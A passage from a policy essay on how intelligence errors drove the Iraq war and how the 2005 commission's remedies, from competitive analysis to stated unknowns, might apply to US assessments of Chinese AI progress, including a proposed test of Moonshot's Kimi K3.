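Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 if a rival acquired nuclear weapons and 10 if it fought a war to prevent that. Attacking then has the lower expected loss if the probability that the rival will acquire them is above 10 per cent. If the agencies can say only that the probability is between 2 and 40 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is between 2 and 40, and a leader can use the same estimate to defend either choice. A range of 20 to 60 per cent is slightly wider, but all of it is above 10, so it supports only attack. Uncertainty does harm here when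 the range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

Debs and Monteiro call the invasion of Iraq an example of the "one percent doctrine", a rule attributed to Vice President Cheney that the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. In the example, the catastrophe would bring a loss of 100, and a war to prevent it would bring a loss of 10. A 1 per cent chance of the catastrophe means an expected loss of 1, so the war would do more harm than it is expected to prevent. If leaders treat the 1 per cent chance as certainty, they count the expected loss as 100 and the war seems worthwhile. By this arithmetic, a 1 per cent chance would justify an attack only if the loss from the catastrophe were more than 100 times the loss from the war.

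In the same example, good intelligence would reduce the expected loss. If the probability that the programme exists is 20 per cent, attacking leads to a loss of 10 and waiting to an average loss of 20. A government that could first find out whether the programme existed would attack in only one case out of five, with an average loss of 2. If the rival also knew that it could not hide the programme, it would not build it, and the loss would fall to zero.

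### Why cheap wars are more often mistaken

The rival's behaviour depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. Spaniel, then a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, explained this with a game in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Attacking would be a waste if the rival never built weapons, but the rival would build them if nobody ever attacked. Neither side can safely settle on one choice, so each has to be unpredictable.

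In such a game, the rival builds just often enough that its enemy expects the same loss from attacking as from waiting. If waiting while the rival builds means a loss of 100 and war means a loss of 10, the rival builds 10 per cent of the time. The attacker cannot tell when, so nine attacks out of ten hit a rival that is building nothing. If war meant a loss of 50, only half would. These percentages come from a simplified game, but Debs and Monteiro's full theory also implies that a preventive war is more likely to be launched against the wrong target when the attacker expects it to be more effective and to bring smaller losses.

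David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, agreed with much of the theory but doubted that it described the Bush administration. He argued that everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons, so a false belief mattered rather than uncertainty. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials could not be sure whether Iraq was arming and thought they might fail to catch a future attempt in time.

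Lake's other main objection is that the administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but not of governing Iraq afterwards. He called the result "the most disastrous and mistaken war of our time". In the example, raising the cost from 10 to 60 raises the threshold from 10 to 60 per cent, so an error about the cost can do as much damage as an error about the weapons. Centrifuge experts could not have corrected the error about the cost, but by Pillar's account the agencies' political analysts had tried to.

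Spaniel himself did not think imperfect information explained the war. By mid-February 2003, with 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, Saddam had become much more cooperative. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, later recalled that Iraqi officials were "almost frantic" to hand over material. Spaniel argued that a government that merely lacked information would have used this chance to learn more, but the United States invaded the next month. Debs and Monteiro answered that Blix's reports at the time were ambiguous. They added that even if American leaders had been certain in March 2003 that Iraq had no programmes, they might still have gone to war, because they also feared what Iraq might do later.

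That last reply weakens the case for blaming the agencies. If leaders feared weapons that Iraq had not yet begun to build, an accurate estimate of its existing weapons would not have reassured them. Debs and Monteiro disagree with Pillar about motives, but on both accounts the United States might have invaded even if the agencies had been right.

### The cost of underestimating

The agencies' underestimates of weapons have so far done less harm than the overestimate of 2002, partly because of luck. In 1990 they did not know how close Iraq was to a nuclear bomb, but Iraq went to war over Kuwait before it had one, and inspectors dismantled the programme afterwards. Al-Qa'ida's biological work had also gone further than the agencies thought, but the group never carried out a biological attack. The lasting harm from underestimating Iraq's programme was indirect, since the mistake helped persuade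 analysts in 2002 to assume the worst.

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 surprised the United States and ended its nuclear monopoly after about four years. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares the shock of DeepSeek's R1 model with the end of that monopoly. The comparison exaggerates what R1 achieved, since it was one strong model among several. But a government that expects a long lead may put off preparations that take years and discover its mistake too late to make up the time.

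The most immediate danger of underestimating a rival's AI is probably hacking. If officials believe a rival's models are a year behind when they are five months behind, banks and hospitals will have seven months less than planned to fix their software. The same mistake could also lead a government to overestimate how much time it has for safety work before the rival catches up.

An overestimate of foreign AI could do harm even without fighting. In RAND's mathematical model of the AI race, a state decides whether to speed up by weighing the benefits it sees in being first against the risks it sees in moving fast. Exaggerated reports of a rival's progress would make delay look more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would bring a decisive military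 advantage, rivals that want to survive have reason to fight over it. They also think that a hurried developer is more likely to lose control of its system and that the race would undermine liberal democracy.

| Error | Weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | Helped justify the invasion of Iraq | Could speed up a race or provoke sabotage or an attack |
| Underestimate | Surprise in 1949; little direct harm from the errors about Iraq before 1991 and al-Qa'ida | Could leave too little time for defences and safety work |

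The right-hand column is inference, since no government is known to have attacked a rival, or suffered a disaster, because it misjudged the rival's AI. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely. An agency that reports every sign of a breakthrough will rarely miss one but will often raise false alarms. The best balance depends on what policymakers do with a warning. A false alarm does little harm if they respond by patching software, but a missile strike may do more harm than the surprise it was meant to prevent.

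### Whether uncertainty about AI restrains or provokes

The most direct study of whether AI could lead to preventive war is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Burdette and Demelash of RAND. They examine three scenarios involving AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

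This ranking suggests that the leading state's intelligence estimates may be more dangerous than its rival's. A leading state that overestimates how quickly its rival is catching up would expect to lose its monopoly soon and might be tempted to strike before then.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises the four variables in a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

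- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well a preventive strategy would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The simple inequality already contains the shift in power, as the loss *L*, and the cost *C*. Adding the chance that an attack works, *s*, gives *p* × *s* × *L* > *C*. A belief that war is coming anyway also favours attack, because only the extra cost of fighting now instead of later then counts. With invented numbers again:

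| Situation | Loss | Chance that attack works | Cost | Attack pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak rival's bomb, as with Iraq | 100 | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| A bomb in a state that can hit back, as with North Korea | 50 | 100% | 40 | 80% |
| Rival AI, air strike likely to work | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 25% |
| Rival AI, air strike unlikely to work | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | Never |
| Rival AI, covert sabotage unlikely to work | 1,000 | 20% | 10 | 5% |

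The main argument for restraint is that a war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, could do as much harm as the danger it was meant to remove. A strike on data centres might also fail to stop the rival, which could have copies of its model elsewhere.

Iran is a recent example of the risks of such strikes. Debs and Monteiro wrote in 2013 that a limited attack was very unlikely to end the Iranian nuclear programme. Attacks in June 2025 and March 2026 hit much of the programme, but according to Modern Diplomacy's *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2026), they left outsiders less certain than before about where Iran's nuclear material was. The files that make up an AI model are much easier to copy and move than uranium.

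Leaders may also doubt that a rival is close to a decisive advantage. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the existence of the United States, partly because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. On this view the loss is much smaller than 1,000. Some theoretical work also supports restraint. In most models of preventive war, states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that the usual models predict too much war. States that keep revising an uncertain forecast have less reason to start a war because of it.

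The opposing case is that leaders facing a possible catastrophe will act on the worst end of the range. According to the later version of the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also think change will be fast and the first developer's lead will last. Clark infers that the risk depends largely on whether leaders come to believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for their advisers, since telling leaders how much AI might change the world could make them more willing to attack, but Clark notes that most people would think it crazy not to tell them.

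A RAND exercise gives this some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response to its appearance, which they could not have carried out in time without bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Those procedures include much of the review that might catch a bad estimate. However, people behave differently in exercises than in office, and the finding doesn't show how often real leaders would attack.

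The South China Morning Post, as quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, reported that Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, had urged agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify striking Chinese data centres. Setting a standard in advance could prevent a hasty decision. But analysts who know which finding would justify an attack may start to look for it, much as the CIA read every feature of the aluminium tubes as a sign of centrifuges.

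Each side could be right about a different kind of attack. Between nuclear powers, an open strike resembles the North Korean case, and doubts about whether it would work are a further reason to wait. Covert sabotage would expose the attacker to much less harm, at least if the target does not retaliate, so even a small chance that a project is dangerous could seem to justify it. If the theory of mistaken wars also applies to sabotage, many of the sabotaged projects would turn out not to have been dangerous.

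### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could create stability. They compare their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none should make one, and nobody has to carry out the threat.

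This would work best under the conditions in which Debs and Monteiro predict peace. Each state sees what the others are doing and responds only to dangerous projects. According to AI Frontiers, the three authors accept that maintaining the scheme would require rivals to communicate, verify one another's claims, observe one another's projects and develop ways to sabotage them. The rivals would also build data centres in remote areas, where an attack would not kill civilians.

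If states cannot see each other's projects, the scheme fails in two ways. A state might go ahead because it expects to escape notice, or it might be attacked over a project that was no threat. AI Frontiers argues that the proposal underestimates this problem. MIRI adds that sabotage might not delay a project for long, which would make threats of sabotage less credible. It also argues that enormous stakes and uncertainty would together make leaders' calculations volatile. A small piece of new evidence could then move a government from waiting to attacking.

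China may know more about American AI than the United States knows about Chinese AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China has strong intelligence services and that American AI projects are probably not secure enough to keep them out. If so, China's beliefs about American AI should usually be fairly accurate. But the paper also says that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies could therefore report an American project accurately and still fail to convince leaders that it mattered. That would be a judgment gap of the kind the commission found in Washington.

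Better security at American laboratories would protect their models from theft but would also make it harder for China to confirm that a project was harmless. A scheme that relies on espionage to reveal what each country is doing therefore conflicts with ordinary efforts to keep secrets, unless the two governments agree on another way to check.

In AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so states are likely to threaten sabotage in any case. MIRI accepts that states will not sit idle. But their argument supports only the claim that states will make threats. If states do so without being able to see what they are threatening, the result is closer to the Iraq case than to nuclear deterrence, where each side could at least count many of the other's missiles.

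Some researchers at RAND would prefer to make attacks less worthwhile. The preventive-attack study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, nearly the opposite of the exposed sites that suit MAIM. In the inequality, these measures lower the chance that an attack works, so a rival needs stronger evidence before attacking makes sense. But dispersal may make projects harder to observe, since satellites easily miss small sites.

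In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its own AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' military uses of AI. This strategy does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down. A government that followed it would still want to know how far China's AI had advanced, but could survive being wrong by several months in either direction.

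## Which of the commission's remedies suit the assessment of foreign AI

The commissioners wrote for a Director of National Intelligence who led 15 agencies. The Intelligence Community now has 18 members, and the most visible work on foreign AI comes from a testing body outside it. Some of the commission's remedies suit this arrangement well, but others depend on experts who would be judging their own employers' rivals.

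### Who judges foreign AI now

In October 2021 William Burns, then director of the CIA, created a Transnational and Technology Mission Center. According to CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology*, it would focus on foreign technological development along with subjects such as climate change and global health. On the same day the CIA (2021) announced a China Mission Center and a programme of Technology Fellows, who would join the agency for one to two years. A question about a Chinese AI model could belong to either center, so someone has to coordinate the two.

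President Biden dealt with AI more directly in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, ordered a review of the government's intelligence priorities within 90 days to better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and chipmaking. That is a different task from assessing how good foreign AI is. A classified annex covered ways to counter adversaries' use of AI and may have gone further.

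The Trump administration came closer to that task in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The plan recommends collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. This item lists five participants: the Intelligence Community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. Unlike many other items in the plan, it names no leader. The plan also asks the Defense Department and the DNI's office to compare how far the security agencies of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. That comparison would help with the slower question of military use, but would not show which laboratory has the best model.

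The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, but that count gives little information about any single recommendation.

In June 2026 Trump revoked NSM-25 and gave the DNI the clearest instruction so far. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the DNI to prioritise collection and analysis of threatening foreign AI, from chips and data centres to applications and government policy. It sets no deadline for this, although four of the other five tasks in the same section are due within 90 or 120 days. Biden had required the main agencies to report on their actions every year for at least five years. Trump's order has no such requirement, so outsiders and even the White House may find it harder to tell whether the DNI has complied.

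CAISI does the public testing. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). He asked it to lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems and to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August, leads it. Trump's announcement, printed in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), gave the force the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The White House has published few details. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force will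 examine risks to banking, energy, transport, farming and the water supply, and consider whether laboratories should have to report security breaches. None of these reported tasks involves judging foreign AI, although Clayton, as DNI, also oversees the agencies that do.

### What earlier reviewers said about readiness

In September 2020, the House Intelligence Committee concluded in *The China Deep Dive* that the intelligence agencies had not adapted enough to China's rise and to changes in technology. The committee also wanted an outside body to review how the agencies managed open-source intelligence. In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and proposed a digital service academy and a civilian reserve of technologists.

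The 2021 report was mostly about how the government should use AI, and neither review compared past estimates of foreign AI with what later proved true. The reviews are better evidence of a shortage of skills than of wrong judgments. Biden's memorandum also referred to a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government" and told agencies to speed up security clearances where appropriate.

Both presidents wanted specialists mainly so that agencies could adopt AI. Trump's measures on hiring and pay appear under the heading "Building Capacity for AI Adoption". A new recruit might therefore install software for other analysts and never study a Chinese laboratory. Managers told the commission in 2005 that they had lost technical analysts in a similar way, by moving them off their subjects.

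### A single leader

The best reason to appoint one leader is that the evidence is spread across agencies and companies. CAISI has test results, the Commerce Department has export records, the National Security Agency has intercepts, and AI companies know who has been copying their models' answers. An official who saw all of it could notice, for example, that nobody was tracking the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Action Plan lists five participants but does not assign this job to any one of them.

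Clayton is the obvious candidate, but he also has a conflicting task. According to Townhall, he said, "The risk of not being first is high." His analysts would be reporting the failure of their own director's project if they concluded that China had overtaken the United States, and would weaken the case for hurrying if they concluded that the American lead was safe. Even without direct pressure, they might find it hard to voice doubts, as analysts did on Iraq.

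Jay Clayton's background matters less. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and national security, not AI research. A DNI can rely on technical deputies, but Clayton must also lead 18 agencies, and his predecessor had planned deep cuts to the office's staff. He doesn't control CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

The remedy would work better if the leader were a full-time official below the DNI who could see CAISI's results by right and was not responsible for winning the AI race. That might still not be enough, because reviewers in 2013 criticized the office of a manager who held a similar post.

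### Scientists on two-year rotations

The strongest argument for rotation is that expertise in AI goes out of date quickly. A permanent analyst who last trained a large model three years ago may not recognize a new method, while someone fresh from a laboratory probably would. For the same reason, two years is probably too long a stay unless visitors keep in touch with their field.

A reserve of outside experts would avoid some of this problem, because its members would keep their ordinary jobs and help when needed. Trump ordered officials to start setting one up within 120 days of his June memorandum, but they are required only to "initiate efforts", so they could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone.

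Pay is an obstacle in both cases. Trump told agencies to use their special pay authorities, but leading laboratories can offer shares as well as large salaries. Security clearances are another obstacle. If a clearance takes six months, a scientist on a one-year posting spends half of it waiting. NSM-25 acknowledged that the American AI industry depends heavily on scientists and engineers from abroad, and some of them may wait longer than most for a clearance.

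The Intelligence Science Board suggested in 2006 putting recruits to work while they wait for their clearances. This would be easier for AI than for weapons or almost any other subject, because a new scientist can download a Chinese model, test it and read the papers about it without a clearance.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

Many of the visiting scientists would come from AI companies and expect to return to them. A researcher who owned shares in an American laboratory could lose money by reporting that a Chinese competitor was better. But the researcher's employer might want less regulation, and a frightening report about China would help its case.

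When people reacted to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, the assessment of a foreign model quickly became an argument about US regulation. According to NDTV, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House AI adviser, argued that China's latest advances meant the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House to work for OpenAI, a Moonshot competitor, called the model genuinely capable. K3 was a strong model, and both statements may have been sincere, but both men may also have had a financial interest in how people responded to it.

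People also bring these interests into official bodies. Sacks is an outside participant in the Super Intelligence Force. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, directs the Office of Personnel Management, which has to help create the reserve of AI experts. Before that he was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The 2021 commission had the same difficulty, because Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. None of this shows that anyone gave biased advice, and their careers may have made these people better informed.

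Dependence on the companies for evidence is harder to fix than the shareholdings of individuals. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to form partnerships with willing companies against distillation, which may include sharing intelligence and joint security research. The companies can decide what to hand over, but the government also has some power over them, because the order directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with limited exceptions. A company that depends on such contracts might hesitate to contradict what officials already believe.

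A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* wanted the government to guard against capture by a few firms. That concern was partly about procurement, but it applies at least as strongly to the views governments form.

Excluding everyone with a financial interest would exclude most people who have trained a frontier model. It would be more practical to make experts declare their holdings and to limit the questions each is asked. A company engineer can say whether a new chip design would work, or whether a claimed training run is plausible. If the question is which of two companies is ahead, someone without shares in either should answer it.

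### An independent institute

CAISI already does part of what the commission wanted from a research institute. It tests models itself, publishes its methods and works outside the intelligence agencies. It has also published results unfavorable to American companies, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to make Chinese AI look bad. In its first study of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found that they cost more and performed worse than American ones. But when it evaluated V4 Pro in 2026, it found the Chinese model cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

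CAISI is still less independent than the commissioners intended. Its head answers to a cabinet department, and it needs American companies' cooperation to test their models before release. The Action Plan also requires CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The results may be worth knowing, but this task makes it easier for a sceptic to dismiss CAISI's technical findings as political.

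The commissioners preferred several competing non-profit institutes that could pay more than the government. For AI, a new institute would need secret evidence as well as good testers, because public tests cannot reveal a hidden or stolen model. If AI companies funded the institute, it would have a conflict of interest even if its staff had none. Several institutes with different funders would reduce this risk, but they would compete for the same few experts.

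### Competitive analysis

Competitive analysis is probably the remedy that suits AI best, because two teams that disagree about a released model can agree on a new test and run it the same week. In 2002, by contrast, two groups of experts examined the same aluminium tubes and still disagreed about what Iraq meant to do with them.

They could ask why CAISI found a widening American lead when the private index that The Decoder cited did not. If they could find out how much of the difference comes from the choice of tests, readers would learn more from that than from either number alone.

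Some assumptions already need to be challenged. The Action Plan says that because the United States leads, the dangers of its own models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. That is sensible given the evidence from 2026, but analysts who took it for granted would look for copies of American models and might miss a Chinese system built for a different purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that much of China's "apparent progress" came from capabilities taken from American models. They may be right, but an analyst who started from that finding could explain away any good Chinese result, much as analysts in 2002 treated Iraq's explanation that its aluminum tubes were for rockets as a cover story.

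Competitive analysis fails if the teams are too similar. Two groups of former employees of the same three laboratories, using the same public tests, would probably make the same mistake. And when the teams disagree, a policymaker can pick the answer he prefers. To make that harder, the teams should write down together what evidence would change each side's mind.

### Open-source specialists

Much of the useful information about Chinese AI is public, and officials have missed it before. IAPS, a think tank, notes that many policymakers seemed surprised by DeepSeek even though public sources had drawn attention to the company months earlier. Paying a few people to read Chinese technical papers and explain them to officials would have cost very little and might have prevented the surprise.

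A specialist assessing AI has to read Chinese, understand how models are trained and be able to run them, as well as find and judge public material. Few people can do all of this, so the agencies would probably need small teams.

Public sources can also repeat one another. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (9 October 2026) reported that the gap between the two countries' best models had fallen to around 3 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence had published the same figure that month, and China Daily, a state newspaper, was probably repeating it. A careless analyst could count the two reports as independent Chinese and American sources, much as readers of the daily briefs on Iraq could mistake repetition for confirmation.

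Even a correct warning may have little effect. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a 2012 warning from the House Intelligence Committee that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well.

### Statements of what is not known

Admitting ignorance, as Silberman wanted, is the cheapest remedy because it needs no new staff or office, but it is easy to do badly. An estimate that describes everything as uncertain does not help a president, and a leader who fears a catastrophe may treat "we do not know" as a reason to act.

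A useful statement would connect each unknown to a decision. For example, analysts might write that the best released Chinese model is about six months behind, that they have no reliable information about unreleased models, and that a stronger unreleased model would matter most for hacking. Officials could then speed up software repairs without waiting to learn whether such a model exists. Each estimate should also have an expiry date, perhaps two or three months for model rankings and a year for the Chinese army's use of AI.

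These statements must also appear in the summary, because some of the 2002 estimate's caveats were left out of its own. The main unknown should therefore be in the first sentence that reports the finding.

### Testing a claim that a Chinese laboratory has moved ahead

Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a widely followed coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July 2026. NDTV reported that it was the first Chinese model to do so. An official might have asked the DNI that day whether Moonshot had overtaken the American labs.

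The leader of the assessment would first have to make the question precise. Moonshot might have the best model for coding, the best released model overall, or the strongest research programme, and each claim needs different evidence. A comparison with "American laboratories" could cover only the models on sale or also include unreleased ones such as Mythos Preview. The claim to test here is that K3 is better overall than every American model the public can use.

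Two teams would then each receive the model, Moonshot's technical report, evidence about its chips, and any secret reports. One would make the best case that K3 was ahead. The other would look for other explanations for its performance, such as tuning to popular tests or copying from American models. The teams would work separately, and nobody with shares in Moonshot's competitors would sit on either one. Company engineers could answer technical questions, and both teams would see the answers.

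CAISI could run the tests for both teams. The teams would have to agree on the tests, and on what counts as a lead, before seeing any results. They could set the threshold for a lead in points on CAISI's scale, where a 200-point difference means that the stronger model's odds of solving a given task are three times as high. In CAISI's evaluation in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

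Each of those scores has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. The teams could therefore agree to treat a lead of less than 40 points as a tie. But a 40-point lead is small, raising a success rate from 50 to only 55 per cent. The teams might also set a higher threshold, perhaps 200 points, for a lead that would matter to policymakers. A lead of that size would raise the success rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

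Weighting CAISI's five fields differently could change the ranking. V4 Pro is strong in mathematics but scored 46 per cent on a semi-private test of abstract reasoning, against 79 for GPT-5.5. The teams should show the result for each field and check whether the overall winner changes with the weights. They should also give every model the same budget on each task, since a model allowed to work longer may solve more.

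Testers would need to look for abilities that do not show up in ordinary use. NSM-25, though no longer in force, offers an example. In it, Biden told the Energy Department to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model's nuclear knowledge within 30 days of receiving the model. The department was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve its performance. The two teams could use the same 30-day limit, with a first answer in about ten days.

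They could agree in advance on how to read the main possible results:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| K3 leads on public tests but not on private ones | Moonshot tuned it to the public tests, or their questions leaked |
| K3 leads on private tests in one field | It is ahead in that field only |
| K3 leads on private tests in most fields, by more than the agreed margin | It has overtaken the American models on sale |
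| K3 does much worse on CAISI's own servers than on Moonshot's | The testers set it up wrongly, or Moonshot's service adds something |
| K3 can do things that no American model can | Copying cannot be the whole explanation |

K3's third place on a general index and its weak hacking results would have shown fairly quickly that the broader claim was wrong, even though the leaderboard result was real.

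It is harder to tell whether Moonshot as a laboratory had moved ahead of its American rivals. The test scores could not settle this, because they leave out unreleased models. A run of later models that kept leading on private tests would be better evidence, especially after American companies had made copying harder. Reliable reports from inside Moonshot about its unreleased models and the speed of its research would help sooner. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast of a nine-month lag. The team arguing for a Chinese lead would also have to explain what was wrong with that forecast, and the other team would have to say which new model would disprove it.
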